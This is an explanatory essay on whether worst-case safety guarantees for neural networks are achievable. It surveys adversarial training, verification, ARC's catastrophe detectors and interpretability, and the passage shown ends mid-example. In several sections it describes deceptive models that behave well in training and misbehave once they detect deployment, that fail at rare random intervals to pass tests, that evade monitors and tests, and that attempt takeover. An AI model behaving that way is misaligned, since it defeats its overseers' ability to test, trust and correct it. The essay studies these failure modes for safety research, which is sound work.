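# Worst-case guarantees for learned AI systems: can they be had, and are they needed?

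## What a worst-case guarantee would promise, and why Christiano wants one

A worst-case guarantee for an AI system gives strong grounds for believing that the system never fails catastrophically within a stated range of cases. Computer scientists routinely ask for such guarantees. For example, someone analysing a sorting program usually wants a bound on its running time that holds for any list, including the hardest one to sort. It is much less clear how to get a comparable guarantee for modern AI systems, because of the way people build them.

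These systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. A procedure called gradient descent sets the weights automatically. It starts from random values, runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs fall short of what the developers wanted, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the shortfall. After enough repetitions, the network does well on the examples and usually on others like them. The source of the examples is called the training distribution. Gradient descent reduces the average error on that distribution, so an input that almost never appears there has almost no influence on the result.

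Training, then, tends to deliver average-case safety, meaning a low rate of failure on inputs drawn from a given distribution. That is enough for many purposes. Suppose a model fails on one input in ten million. A million tests would miss the failure about nine times in ten, and a company that then served a billion requests should expect around a hundred failures. That would be tolerable if each failure were a garbled translation, but not if a single one could do permanent damage on a large scale.

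### Christiano's case

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to get AI systems to do what people intend), argued in 2018 that if a powerful system fails catastrophically, it may cause irreversible harm before anyone can retrain it. He therefore wanted assurance that a system would never fail too badly, even on new kinds of input and even when failure is unlikely.

Much of Christiano's optimism depends on asking only that a system never fail too badly, which is a weaker demand than that it never fail. In what he called a benign failure, the system meets a situation it does not know how to handle, and behaves erratically or lets an outside attacker exploit it. Christiano compared such failures to holes in computer security. Like human incompetence, they can be dangerous where the stakes are already high, but they do not push the world steadily in any particular direction.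 He thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate them in the worst case. In a malign failure, the system stays competent and uses its intelligence to do harm in pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Such failures systematically favour whatever AI systems pursue when they go wrong, at the expense of what people value, and they threaten humanity even in the absence of other dangerous technology. Christiano judged them less likely than benign failures and possibly avoidable altogether.

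Christiano acknowledged that the line between the two can blur. A system might predict a person's preferences, then search all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the search will find a very effective way to achieve something the person does not want, so incompetence in the first step produces malign behaviour in the second. Christiano hoped to sharpen the line by aiming for corrigible systems, which leave people able to correct them, instead of systems that try to do whatever is best. He called that hope highly speculative.

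His other condition concerns the overseer, the person or system of people and AIs that judges whether an output is acceptable. Christiano thought his techniques were much more likely to work if the overseer was significantly smarter than the model being trained. He hoped to achieve this through amplification, in which a person works with many copies of an existing AI system to reach judgments that neither could reach alone. With a strong enough overseer, the aim is fairly concrete. It is to find a model that never produces an output the overseer would diagnose as catastrophically bad. He suspected that other safety researchers were pessimistic about reliability partly because they pictured a model far smarter than whoever was checking it.

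Christiano suggested adversarial training, verification and transparency as possible routes to a worst-case guarantee, writing as an outsider who worked on none of them at the time. He thought all three were very difficult but saw no convincing proof that any was hopeless. If nobody can make learned systems behave acceptably in the worst case, even when the only failures to rule out are malign ones and an overseer can recognise them, then he would seriously doubt that aligned machine learning is feasible.

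### Low stakes and high stakes

The case for a worst-case guarantee depends on failures being irreversible, and Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) describes situations where they are not. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions, and only its average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect fresh data and retrain. If the inputs change and the system starts to behave badly, its developers keep training it on the new inputs until it adapts, and the total harm in the meantime stays small.

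The essay states this formally. Suppose the system makes T decisions. Let ρ be the most harm any one decision can do if the system behaves well ever after, and let k be the delay, counted in decisions, between gathering data and deploying a model trained on it. The low-stakes goal is for the total outcome to fall short of an aligned model's by at most a constant times ρk√T. Quadrupling the number of decisions then doubles the permitted loss, so the permitted loss per decision halves. In the long run, only the average matters. But the bound is useful only when ρk, the damage possible before retraining catches up, is small compared with everything at stake. If one decision could ruin everything, ρ is so large that the bound gives no meaningful guarantee.

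Gradient descent provably meets a bound of this form only for convex problems, a simple class that does not include training neural networks. Christiano expected, on heuristic grounds, that something similar would hold for networks, and said he would revise his view if experiments showed otherwise. A low-stakes setting can still be dangerous. In a world with so many safeguards that every big change takes thousands of small steps, people could gradually lose control if they could not understand the steps.

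High-stakes settings are those where a few decisions can be fatal. Daniel Ziegler, who led adversarial training research at the safety organisation Redwood Research, expected powerful AI to create such settings. In the 2022 podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, he told the host, Filan, that a very intelligent system with almost any ability to influence the world could probably cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a small number of actions if it tried. Ziegler credited Christiano with splitting alignment into the problem of judging outputs well and the problem of high stakes. Solving the first problem doesn't solve the second, because a perfect judgment of each output may take too many resources to use on every action after deployment. The trained system itself therefore has to act correctly every time, or very nearly. Asked how low the risk should go,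 Ziegler said that AI systems should never take control from humanity, while more recoverable failures might be tolerable at some low rate.

### What "worst" can range over

A guarantee covers some range of cases, which discussions of worst-case safety often leave unstated. Let s be the training seed, meaning the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, and let T(s) be the weights that the run produces. Let C(x, T(s)) equal 1 if the network with those weights gives a catastrophic output on input x, and 0 otherwise. Average-case safety means that C equals 1 with probability at most some small ε when x is drawn from a given distribution D.

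One way to strengthen this is to hold the network fixed and range over inputs:

C(x, T(s)) = 0 for every input x.

This is the reading closest to Christiano's 2018 aim, and it concerns one finished network, the one that somebody is about to deploy.

Another way is to hold the standard of testing fixed and range over seeds. Call a seed bad if its network fails on more than a fraction ε of inputs from D. The demand is then that no seed is bad or, less strictly, that

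Pr[s is bad] ≤ δ

for some small δ. This is a claim about a recipe for training, and about how much luck its success requires.

Neither claim implies the other. A developer might prove that the network from one seed is safe on every input, while the next seed yields a network that fails on half of them. Conversely, a thousand seeds might each yield a network that fails on exactly one of a billion equally likely inputs, with a different input for each seed. Every seed then passes with a failure rate of one in a billion, but none of the networks is safe on every input. For any given input, at least 999 of the 1,000 networks are safe, so a high chance of safety on each input doesn't imply that even one network is safe on all of them.

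Then there is the question of what the model is trying to do. Here the guarantee belongs to the network together with the precautions around it, such as tests, monitors and limits on its actions. Let G stand for those precautions and π for a course of behaviour that the model is capable of. The demand is that

G prevents catastrophe for every π,

including whichever π a model bent on harm would pick. This can hold for a network that is unsafe taken alone, if the precautions catch whatever it attempts. In the other direction, a network that really gives no catastrophic output on any input needs no such precautions, whatever its aims, provided that C also counts outputs that do harm only in combination.

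Ziegler's interview with Filan shows why a model's aims matter to anyone who relies on tests. A low failure rate on the training distribution doesn't rule out a model that behaves well in training while intending to misbehave later. Such a model could wait for a striking change in its inputs that reveals it has been deployed. If it can't tell training from deployment, it could misbehave at random, rarely enough that it probably never does so in training but often enough that it eventually does in deployment.

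### How common, or whether any exist

People switch between these readings without noticing, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) just after he noticed himself doing it. He mainly warns against confusing two sources of danger that both lead people to say "assume the worst".

One source of risk is a misaligned model. If it has a goal its developers would block, it will search for whatever they have overlooked. If ten clever people check its proposals for hidden traps, it will probably find a trap that they miss. Only a small fraction of possible actions would be devastating, but that offers no protection because the model is selecting for those actions. Shlegeris concluded that this case does require a system that one can strongly argue is infallible.

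The other source is gradient descent, which is not an adversary. It may well produce a misaligned model, perhaps because most of the models that score well in training are misaligned. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, argues that more paths lead to deceptive models than to robustly aligned ones, and Shlegeris read this as a claim about proportions. If half the models that training might find were aligned, humanity would have an even chance. A bad model that no training run produces does no harm, so the risk depends on how common bad models are.

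Suppose that 1 training run in 100 yields a hostile model. A developer who does a single run and deploys the result has a 1% chance of deploying a hostile model, and halving the share of bad runs halves that risk. Now suppose the run has gone wrong, and the hostile model has 100 routes to causing a disaster, of which the developer has closed 99. The remaining danger would be 1% if the model chose a route at random, but it takes the open one, so closing the other 99 does little more than delay the model until it finds the hundredth.

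The two interact when a developer tests finished models. Suppose the test catches 90% of the bad ones. If the bad models are merely incompetent, testing cuts their share among the models that pass from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000. If they are hostile and can work out what the test looks for, they may all evade it in the same way, and the share stays at about 1 in 100. Shlegeris made the strong general claim that removing some but not all of the strategies a misaligned AI could use to get through training is hardly progress.

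Under his distinction, nobody has to show that every conceivable seed gives a safe model, and a 1% failure rate would be a large improvement on 50%. How reassuring that rate is depends on how it was estimated. If hostile models behave well under test, counting the ones that misbehave will not reveal the true rate. The risk also grows with the number of runs. If the world carries out a hundred independent runs, each with a 1% chance of going wrong, there is about a 63% chance that at least one does.

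The distinction also determines what people should argue about. In the hostile case, the right answer to someone who calls a feared action far-fetched is that a strong search is aimed at finding exactly such actions. The sceptic then has to show that there is no such search, or that the harmful actions do not exist or are too hard to find. If the fear is instead that most available models are bad, the dispute is about the actual proportion of bad models, and showing that one is possible does not resolve it.

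### The worst case as a research method

Assuming the worst case can also be useful without predicting that it will happen. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives an example from cryptography. The inventors of public-key cryptography assumed an eavesdropper who reads every message, though they did not suppose that most messages have one. A scheme that survives such an eavesdropper also works in every milder situation, and the pessimistic assumption is simple to reason about. Mary Phuong, whom Shlegeris quotes, similarly separates the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to focus one's efforts on the worlds where they do.

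Christiano described his own way of working in similar terms in 2021. He proposes an algorithm for training an aligned AI, then looks for a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned one, which strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. If he finds such a story, he changes the algorithm, or adds an explicit assumption about the world that rules the story out, and repeats the process. For example, training on human judgments fails if the AI finds plans whose harm people cannot see. A smarter, amplified overseer might see the harm, but the model may have learned things from its data that even this overseer cannot access, so he has to keep looking for an algorithm. The 
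method appeals to him because it is fast, since thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than working out how it behaves in practice. The results also do not depend on guessing what future AI will look like.

Christiano put the chance of finding an algorithm that survives this process at 25–50%. Surviving means that nobody can think of a plausible failure story, which is weaker than a guarantee that no failure exists. One commenter argued that however careful the designers are, a habit the model has learned will misfire in some circumstance they never considered. Christiano replied that he starts with a story this vague, then asks what the habit and the circumstance are and why they lead to disaster. He drops the story if the details contradict each other, and otherwise looks for a new algorithm or a new assumption. He admitted that deciding when a story has enough detail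 takes discretion.

A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* said that worst-case problems in machine learning usually have no solution because of the "no free lunch" theorem. A learner that assumes nothing about the world has no basis for predicting it. A reply agreed that this rules out guaranteeing good predictions, but not every other goal. A learner can sensibly aim to do nearly as well as the best available alternative even in the worst case, and requiring a robot not to deliberately murder its owner might be a similarly modest demand. The reply left open whether that demand is feasible.

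The sharpest exchange was over Christiano's intuition that it should be possible to avoid egregious misalignment however the empirical facts turn out. He had first called it an extreme and somewhat strange failure. One commenter found this a bizarre description of what happens by default when one optimises hard for almost anything, and complained that nobody could yet write code that avoids it. Another pointed out that most possible bridge designs fall over, yet anyone could reliably win money betting that newly finished bridges will stand. The rejoinder was that this relies on somebody knowing how to sketch a bridge that stands.

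Christiano preferred a comparison with software. If opening a compressed file made a computer record its owner's keystrokes and send them to a stranger, he would call that a strange and extreme failure, and one that well-written code should rule out whatever the facts about compression. It might still be the default for careless code. He was hopeful because the failure is so clearly different from anything the programmer wanted, though he granted that this does not make it easy to avoid. He had no such hope for a bridge that stands in the worst case; his gut reaction was to ask why that would be possible. His argument relies substantially on the software comparison, which is so far an undemonstrated intuition about which failures are avoidable.

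Wei Dai asked why cryptography, where flaws have turned up in systems with security proofs, had not made Christiano much more pessimistic. Christiano answered that theorists can usually describe possible attacks on a practical system well in advance, but people build it anyway because they do not care enough about security. He also guessed that for almost any real system with a supposed proof of security, a layperson with some theoretical background could quickly name attacks that the proof does not exclude. If he is right, theorists are paranoid enough, and the problem is the attacks their proofs do not cover. He was unsure how far the comparison applies to alignment, because alignment is more about not creating an adversary than about withstanding one.

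## The objection that catastrophe cannot be specified or ruled out by search

Two of the routes Christiano suggested are adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a model fail and trains the model not to fail on them, and verification, which tries to prove that no such inputs exist. Critics object that a search can always miss some of these inputs, and that nobody can say precisely what a proof should rule out.

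### Searching for failures

Adversarial training adds an adversary, which may be a person or another AI system, to the ordinary training loop. The adversary proposes an input, the model responds, and an overseer decides whether the response is catastrophic. If it is, the developers add the example to the training data and train the model further. The adversary then attacks the updated model. When the attacks stop succeeding, the developers hope that no failures remain.

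Christiano stated the main difficulty himself. Suppose it takes 2^N seconds to find the Nth failure. A year is about 2^25 seconds, so a year of searching turns up roughly 25 failures, and a thousand years would add only ten more. Once the model is in use, it will encounter far more inputs than the testers could try, including some that cause failures they missed.

A commenter on Christiano's 2018 essay added that an adversary with enough extra information might find every failure, but the developers would still have no strong argument that it had, and a worst-case guarantee requires such an argument.

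The best-known attempt to reach very high reliability this way is now mainly of historical interest. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, describes a system that continued short stories. Given three sentences, it had to add a fourth that did not describe an injury to any character. Injury stood in for catastrophe. One model wrote candidate sentences, and a classifier rejected those it judged to describe an injury. The team trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled passages, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each. In the first round, contractors wrote passages that described injuries but that the classifier let through. In the second, a language model paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

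Contractors took 20 minutes on average to find a failure in the original classifier unaided, and 13 minutes with the tool. For the final classifier, they took 44 and 26 minutes. Performance on ordinary passages did not change. Of 2,447 injurious passages in the test set, the original and final classifiers each missed two. Both rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, though raters liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones.

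Doubling the time an attacker needs to find a failure is a small gain for anyone who wants a guarantee. If each failure takes twice as long to find as the one before, as in Christiano's example, fixing a single failure would double that time. Redwood soon said that its first account had been too positive. A team member had found a glaring failure in about 40 minutes. At an ordinary 50% cut-off, the classifier also let through more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted attacks, most of them injurious.

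The team attributed this partly to its own choices. Contractors had mostly supplied borderline cases, so the classifier was trained on few of the worst ones, and the team had updated it only once during the final round. The task was also a poor stand-in for malign failure, because a small classifier can miss an injury simply by misunderstanding the sentence. Redwood proposed moving to tasks in which only a competent model can cause a catastrophe, so that a competent model can also avoid one by holding back. The experiment is good evidence that adversarial training does not easily produce robustness, but we can learn little from it about the failures Christiano most wanted to prevent.

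Later safety classifiers appear to hold up better, though on different tasks. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) write that the Constitutional Classifiers of 2025 and 2026, filters trained on synthetic examples derived from written rules, strongly resist sophisticated attacks. But the evidence comes entirely from red-teaming, in which people try to break a system, and they point out that this shows only that the attempted attacks failed. The commenter's objection from 2018 therefore still applies to these much stronger filters.

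### Describing inputs instead of producing them

One reply is to let the adversary describe a class of dangerous inputs instead of constructing one. Some dangerous inputs are hard to construct during training, such as a detailed future situation or the factors of a number that nobody can yet factorise. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) develops this proposal, which came from Christiano. The adversary's description, called a pseudo-input, might be "any input that contains a news report from 2035". The overseer estimates how the model would behave on such inputs, and training penalises the model if the predicted behaviour is bad.

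Pseudo-inputs have to meet two conditions. If the model would behave unacceptably somewhere, the adversary must be able to find a description that exposes it. It must also remain fairly easy for a good model to pass on every description. The second condition excludes a description such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", which presupposes the failure, so that no model could pass. Hubinger preferred to weight descriptions by how likely they are to come up. For a description α, the quantity to keep low is

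P(α) × P(unacceptable behaviour | α),

where P(α) is the probability that an input in deployment fits α. If 1 input in 1,000 fits the description and the model misbehaves on half of those, the product is 0.0005. The adversary looks for the description with the largest product, and training pushes that product down.

The standard for acceptable behavior is deliberately low. Honest mistakes meet it, and so does doing nothing interesting. Hubinger follows Christiano in asking that people could be happy with any model that always behaves acceptably and performs well on average, and that requiring acceptable behavior should not make training much harder.

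Relaxation moves much of the difficulty to the overseer, who must predict the model's behaviour on inputs that nobody can give the model. Hubinger's conditions for success are demanding. When the overseer judges the risk to be low, it must be low. For every dangerous model, the adversary must be able to find, without too much trouble, a description that would convince the overseer of the danger. Training must also be able to reach a model that the overseer can confidently clear. Convincing the overseer is likely to depend on tools for looking inside the model, and on whether a deceptive model could fool those tools.

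Rare, random misbehaviour isn't tied to a particular class of inputs, so there is no class to describe. Ordinary testing gives some protection against it, provided that training and deployment are alike and each step is independent. Hubinger starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After n acceptable steps in training, the probability of at least one failure in m steps of deployment is then m/(n + m + 1). After a million acceptable steps, the risk of failure is about 0.1% over the next thousand steps, but a failure is almost certain over the next billion.

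### Proving that no failure exists

Verification tries to prove that no input in a given set makes a network break a given specification. A common method starts with the range of values that each input number can have, calculates the range of every unit in the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output. If the final range contains no forbidden value, the proof is complete, and it can cover infinitely many inputs at once.

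These ranges include every possible value, but they may also include impossible ones. Suppose two units both carry the same number x, between 0 and 1, and a third unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. A method that tracks only ranges doesn't record that the two numbers are equal, so it gives a range of −1 to 1. Such errors accumulate in a deep network. Kezins and colleagues consider the resulting bounds too loose to be useful for transformers, the design behind modern language models, while exact solvers require too much computation.

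Testing every possible input to a language model is infeasible. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a black-box verifier, which can query a model but not look inside it, must in the worst case query every input, since any prompt it skips could be the exception. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are 50,000^10, or about 10^47, prompts of just ten tokens. At a billion billion queries per second, checking them all would take about 3 × 10^21 years.

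That figure applies only to black-box checking. A verifier that reads the weights can check many inputs at once, as the range method does. Christiano also pointed out that developers can train a network to be easier to verify. They can also choose a property that is easy to verify because the network satisfies it with room to spare. For example, if any output above 10 is dangerous and the true maximum is 2, a crude upper bound of 7 is good enough.

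### What the proof should rule out

The commenter on the 2018 essay wrote that specification "seems like a deal-breaker" for verification unless other methods can help, because nobody can write down a good specification of what people want. Christiano agreed that the problem looked unfixable at first sight. Adversarial training needs only an overseer who recognises a catastrophe when shown one, whereas verification needs a criterion precise enough to apply to inputs that nobody will look at. Christiano proposed three ways around this but thought none of them was satisfactory alone.

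Developers could use a model of the overseer as the specification. They would train one model to predict the overseer's verdicts, then prove that the main model never produces an output that this overseer model would reject. The overseer model may be wrong, but it does not have to run after deployment, so it can be much slower than the main model, and developers can use the extra time to make it more reliable. Verification would then make the faster main model reliable too.

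Amplification might supply the reliable overseer model. If developers have a trusted model of a person answering questions, they can combine many copies into a trusted model of the amplified person. They use this combined model as the specification for a faster model, amplify the faster model, and repeat. The whole process depends on the first trusted model. Christiano hoped to make obtaining it manageable by limiting it to a narrow range of questions, by using a weaker model, or by replacing the person with a simple, explicit core of reasoning.

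Christiano's remaining idea does not need a specification. An adversary looks for one bad input. The opposite task, called the dual, is to list every input and show that each is safe, but this list is exponentially long. Proof methods shorten the task by also allowing the adversary attacks that no real input could produce. In the subtraction example, the range method in effect lets the adversary give two equal units different values. If even this stronger adversary cannot cause a failure, no real input can either, and the proof is short. Christiano suggested keeping the stronger adversary and extending a catastrophe checker to judge these impossible attacks. Developers would then train an adversary to find an attack that the checker flags. Failing to find one would not be a proof in the usual sense. Christiano said only that the result would have "a subtle statistical interpretation". It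 is also hard to see how a checker should judge a situation that could never arise.

The commenter accepted that verification might pass a guarantee from one model to another in theory, but expected it to take too much compute, because most methods assume unlimited fast access to the specification. Christiano replied that if the specification takes somewhat more compute to run than the model, verification should need only somewhat more compute too. The commenter then argued that a worst-case guarantee would need orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and that the gap would widen as the environment became more complex.

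Christiano doubted that this was true in general. The property might be easy, meaning that a random network has it or that any given network is close to one that does. The behaviour developers are training for might meanwhile be hard enough to use almost all of the network's capacity. In that case verification might add little to the total effort. The commenter conceded that the number of queries was not a clear obstruction. Harmlessness could be an easy property, since a random network produces harmless gibberish. But people who want a guarantee want it for a capable network, and Christiano gave no example of a large one whose harmlessness takes little effort to prove.

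### Impossibility theorems and working verifiers

Some general theorems appear to rule out worst-case guarantees altogether. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, measures the complexity of a string by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. If a fixed proof system proves only true statements, then for large enough n it cannot prove, for any particular case x, that x both complies with a policy and has complexity above n. If it could, a short program could search through all the proofs, find such a proof and print x. That program would be a description of x shorter than n, which contradicts the proof. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case of high complexity.

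The conclusion goes further than the argument supports. The contradiction comes from proving that x is complex, which a developer does not need to do. For example, if a policy requires every output to have an even number of characters, a verifier can check this by counting, however complex the output. Theorems of this type also concern a single method that must work for every case. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, but programmers often write programs that provably stop. Similarly, a developer who needs one certified network can train it to be checkable and discard any network that is hard to check. The open question is whether such a network can also be highly capable. Hasan also allows for certificates that cover one case at a time.

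Current verifiers for language models certify something much narrower than Christiano had in mind. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model's reply to a single prompt satisfies a rule. A language model writes its reply one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the possible replies form a branching tree. BEAVER repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished branch. When a reply is complete, an automatic check called an oracle decides whether it satisfies the rule. If the replies that have passed account for 70% of the probability and those that have failed account for 10%, the chance of an acceptable reply is between 70% and 90%, whatever the unfinished branches contain.

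The team tested five models with 4 billion to 70 billion weights, using rules against leaking email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. A prompt counted as risky if the model broke the rule more than 10% of the time. On toxicity, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a verifier based on random sampling. The largest model was risky on 279 of 300 toxicity prompts and certifiably safe on one, where "safe" still allowed a failure rate of up to 10%. Replies were limited to 16 or 32 tokens, and longer ones make the tree grow rapidly. Each bound covers a single prompt, so Wadhwa and colleagues have to sample prompts to draw conclusions about a whole distribution. Sampling gives statistical confidence about prompts of that kind, but no proof that covers all of them. The bounds also depend on the accuracy of the oracle, which in the toxicity test was another learned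 classifier.

Kezins and colleagues tried to certify safety classifiers built from three models, the largest with 8 billion weights. They ran 10,000 toxic examples through each classifier and recorded the inputs to its last layer as points. They then drew boxes around these points and checked whether the last layer would label everything inside a box as toxic. That layer computes a weighted sum and feeds it into a function that always increases, so testing the corner with the lowest sum is enough.

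No classifier passed, because each box contained points that the classifier would label harmless. The boxes were only part of the problem, since some of the original toxic examples also received very low scores. For the 8-billion-weight classifier, a single box captured just 23% of the toxic examples that the team had held back. The team then replaced the boxes with a probability distribution fitted to the toxic examples. At the standard cut-off, the classifiers correctly labelled between 55% and 90% of that distribution. Even a perfect result would have covered only the last layer, with no guarantee about how the earlier layers represent new toxic text.

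### Detectors in place of specifications

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano now leads, would let AI models judge what counts as a catastrophe. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a catastrophe detector C, built from a group of AI models that investigate an output and return 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. C then serves as the overseer in the adversarial training of a model M. Developers search for a distribution of inputs x that maximizes the average of C(M(x)), while training M to minimize that average.

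One obstacle is that the average is very hard to estimate when catastrophes are rare, and most of ARC's research is about that. The other is that M may be smarter than C, and find catastrophic outputs that C labels harmless. Christiano's 2018 proposal avoided this problem by assuming an overseer smarter than the model. (Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, denies that alignment needs a judge so hard to fool.)

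ARC plans to make C robust enough that M could fool it only by deliberately trying to. An anomaly detector A would then return 1 if C had returned 0 for a different reason than it usually did in training. The developers would train M to minimise the average of max{C(M(x)), A(x)}, which penalises outputs that look catastrophic or that look harmless for an unusual reason. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by an ARC researcher in a personal capacity, says that nobody has managed to turn the idea of A into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that work on it has mostly been set aside for now.

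The same researcher considers "the most neglected part of ARC's agenda" to be the question of what to align a model to. ARC's methods need a mathematically defined function, even a slow and impractical one, that scores outputs or states of the world. The user's approval is not an adequate score as it stands, because an AI could win it either by making the world better or by influencing the user's judgment, and a good score would have to distinguish the two.

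In the discussion under *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano suggested a way to detect a takeover attempt that relies on people's later judgment, so nobody has to define a catastrophe in advance. He proposed using the model's internal workings to estimate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if he investigated the incident. He expects this probability to spike when the model starts trying to take over. The method fails if the AI can take over in a way that an investigation would miss. Christiano's fallback is to ask what people would find if they shut down all the AI and investigated at the most damning moment. He thought that answers to questions like this would provide most of what people want, but that the approach was still far from foolproof. At some point the question has to refer to what causes people's observations, not just to the observations. He has some ideas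 about how to do that, but told another commenter that they were far from complete.

One critic in that discussion doubted that the model contains the information needed. On this view, alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves and their circumstances. Following an instruction literally can be helpful in one setting and negligent in another, and nothing in the weights determines which consequences matter or to whom. The critic accepted that people can specify narrower properties, such as whether a system read data it should not have read or took an irreversible action without confirmation. This concession is useful because a worst-case guarantee requires specifying what counts as disaster, not everything that makes service good. Rules about these narrower properties could form part of that specification, though a capable model might still do great harm through a series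 of steps that each comply with them.

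## The objection that networks cannot be understood well enough

Christiano's remaining route to a worst-case guarantee is transparency, which means looking inside a model to work out when it would fail. Critics object that nobody can show such an inspection finds every failure.

### Looking inside a model

Christiano's hope in 2018 rested on how gradient descent builds a network. He argued that a malign failure takes intelligence, and that training makes part of a network intelligent only if that part does something on the training data. A model that will later harm people must therefore do so with machinery that already runs during training, while the model happens to behave well. He thought such a model must also, in some sense, be checking for the conditions that would make it misbehave. If so, inspectors can study the model on data they already have, without imagining every future input.

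He illustrated this with aliens who simulate human evolution in order to produce a mathematician. The humans they extract solve every problem the aliens give them, especially after a few generations of selection against those who refuse. The aliens might conclude from behaviour alone that humans always do the work faithfully. If they could read the humans' thoughts, they might discover that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they saw a chance to escape.

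A commenter replied that transparency tools add safety but give no guarantee, because probably nobody can ensure that the tools reveal every failure in a form people understand. Christiano himself warned against relying on the tools to repair a model. Suppose a model has ten ways to fail and the tools can reveal eight of them. If developers keep training until the tools reveal no failures, the model may be left with only the two failures that the tools cannot reveal. He advised anyone with doubts about their methods to treat a catastrophic flaw as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

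In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda made a broader case against relying on interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had once thought it a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive model can tell people whatever they want to hear, while faking its internal processing seems much harder. He came to think that this argument holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Interpretability tools miss some things and misdescribe others, and researchers have no independent record of what a network is doing to check their findings against. It is also much easier to find evidence of deception than to prove that there is none, and he asked whether ruling it out would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model. He held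 this view tentatively, since large numbers of AI researchers might change what is possible.

One commenter suggested that people who understand 99.9% of a model could run only that part, leaving out the 0.1% that might contain deception. Another answered that, as of 2025, no explanation accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny pieces of network it covered. A further reply was that a model rebuilt from the understood part can still contain things nobody has understood, because it can include exact numerical values copied from the original. Many rules that make sense individually might also combine into something nobody expected.

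### More legible neurons

Findings from late 2026 make the parts of networks look less mysterious. A neuron is a unit that combines its inputs into a single number, and some neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. One in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

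Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers misread this evidence. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detected a V shape common to cats and cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. He and his colleagues had originally found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of that image model. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

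Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a compatible result at Anthropic by examining what neurons add to a model's output, as well as what activates them. For example, one neuron adds the name "John" in response to two unrelated prompts, one about a password cracker called John the Ripper and one asking who wrote one of the Gospels. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

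Knowing what each part of a network does is far from knowing everything the network can do. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong. Deception, like other thinking, depends on how the parts interact. An ARC researcher points out that no single neuron can be deceptive, so checking neurons one at a time would find no deception in any model.

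The figures are also averages over ordinary text. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. Keeping just the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons at each token raised the tested model's prediction error by only 2.9%. But behaviour that appears once in a billion inputs has almost no effect on average error, so the discarded neurons could still be needed for it. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Someone tracing a larger model's behaviour would therefore have more neurons to follow, even if each neuron were easy to describe.

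*Media Monitor* also reports two sceptical reactions to Cammarata. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

The practical value of legible neurons is easier to show. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in modified models. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the job. Leading teams have meanwhile turned towards uses like these. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda described his team's move away from reverse-engineering whole networks, and in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey reported a similar shift at Anthropic. Lindsey largely cited urgent needs, such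 as investigating recent misbehaviour and monitoring models that increasingly reason without writing their thoughts down. These reasons don't show that complete understanding is impossible, but fewer people are now pursuing it.

### Estimates that nobody has to understand

ARC agrees that people will never fully understand a large network. It wants an explanation in a formal language, perhaps as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use the explanation to estimate how often the model causes a catastrophe. ARC wants heuristic arguments about networks and doesn't require proofs. Mathematicians accepted a simple argument of this kind that there are infinitely many twin primes, though they had no proof.

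Suppose a catastrophe detector gives a positive result only when three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is

10^-6 × 10^-6 × 10^-6 = 10^-18.

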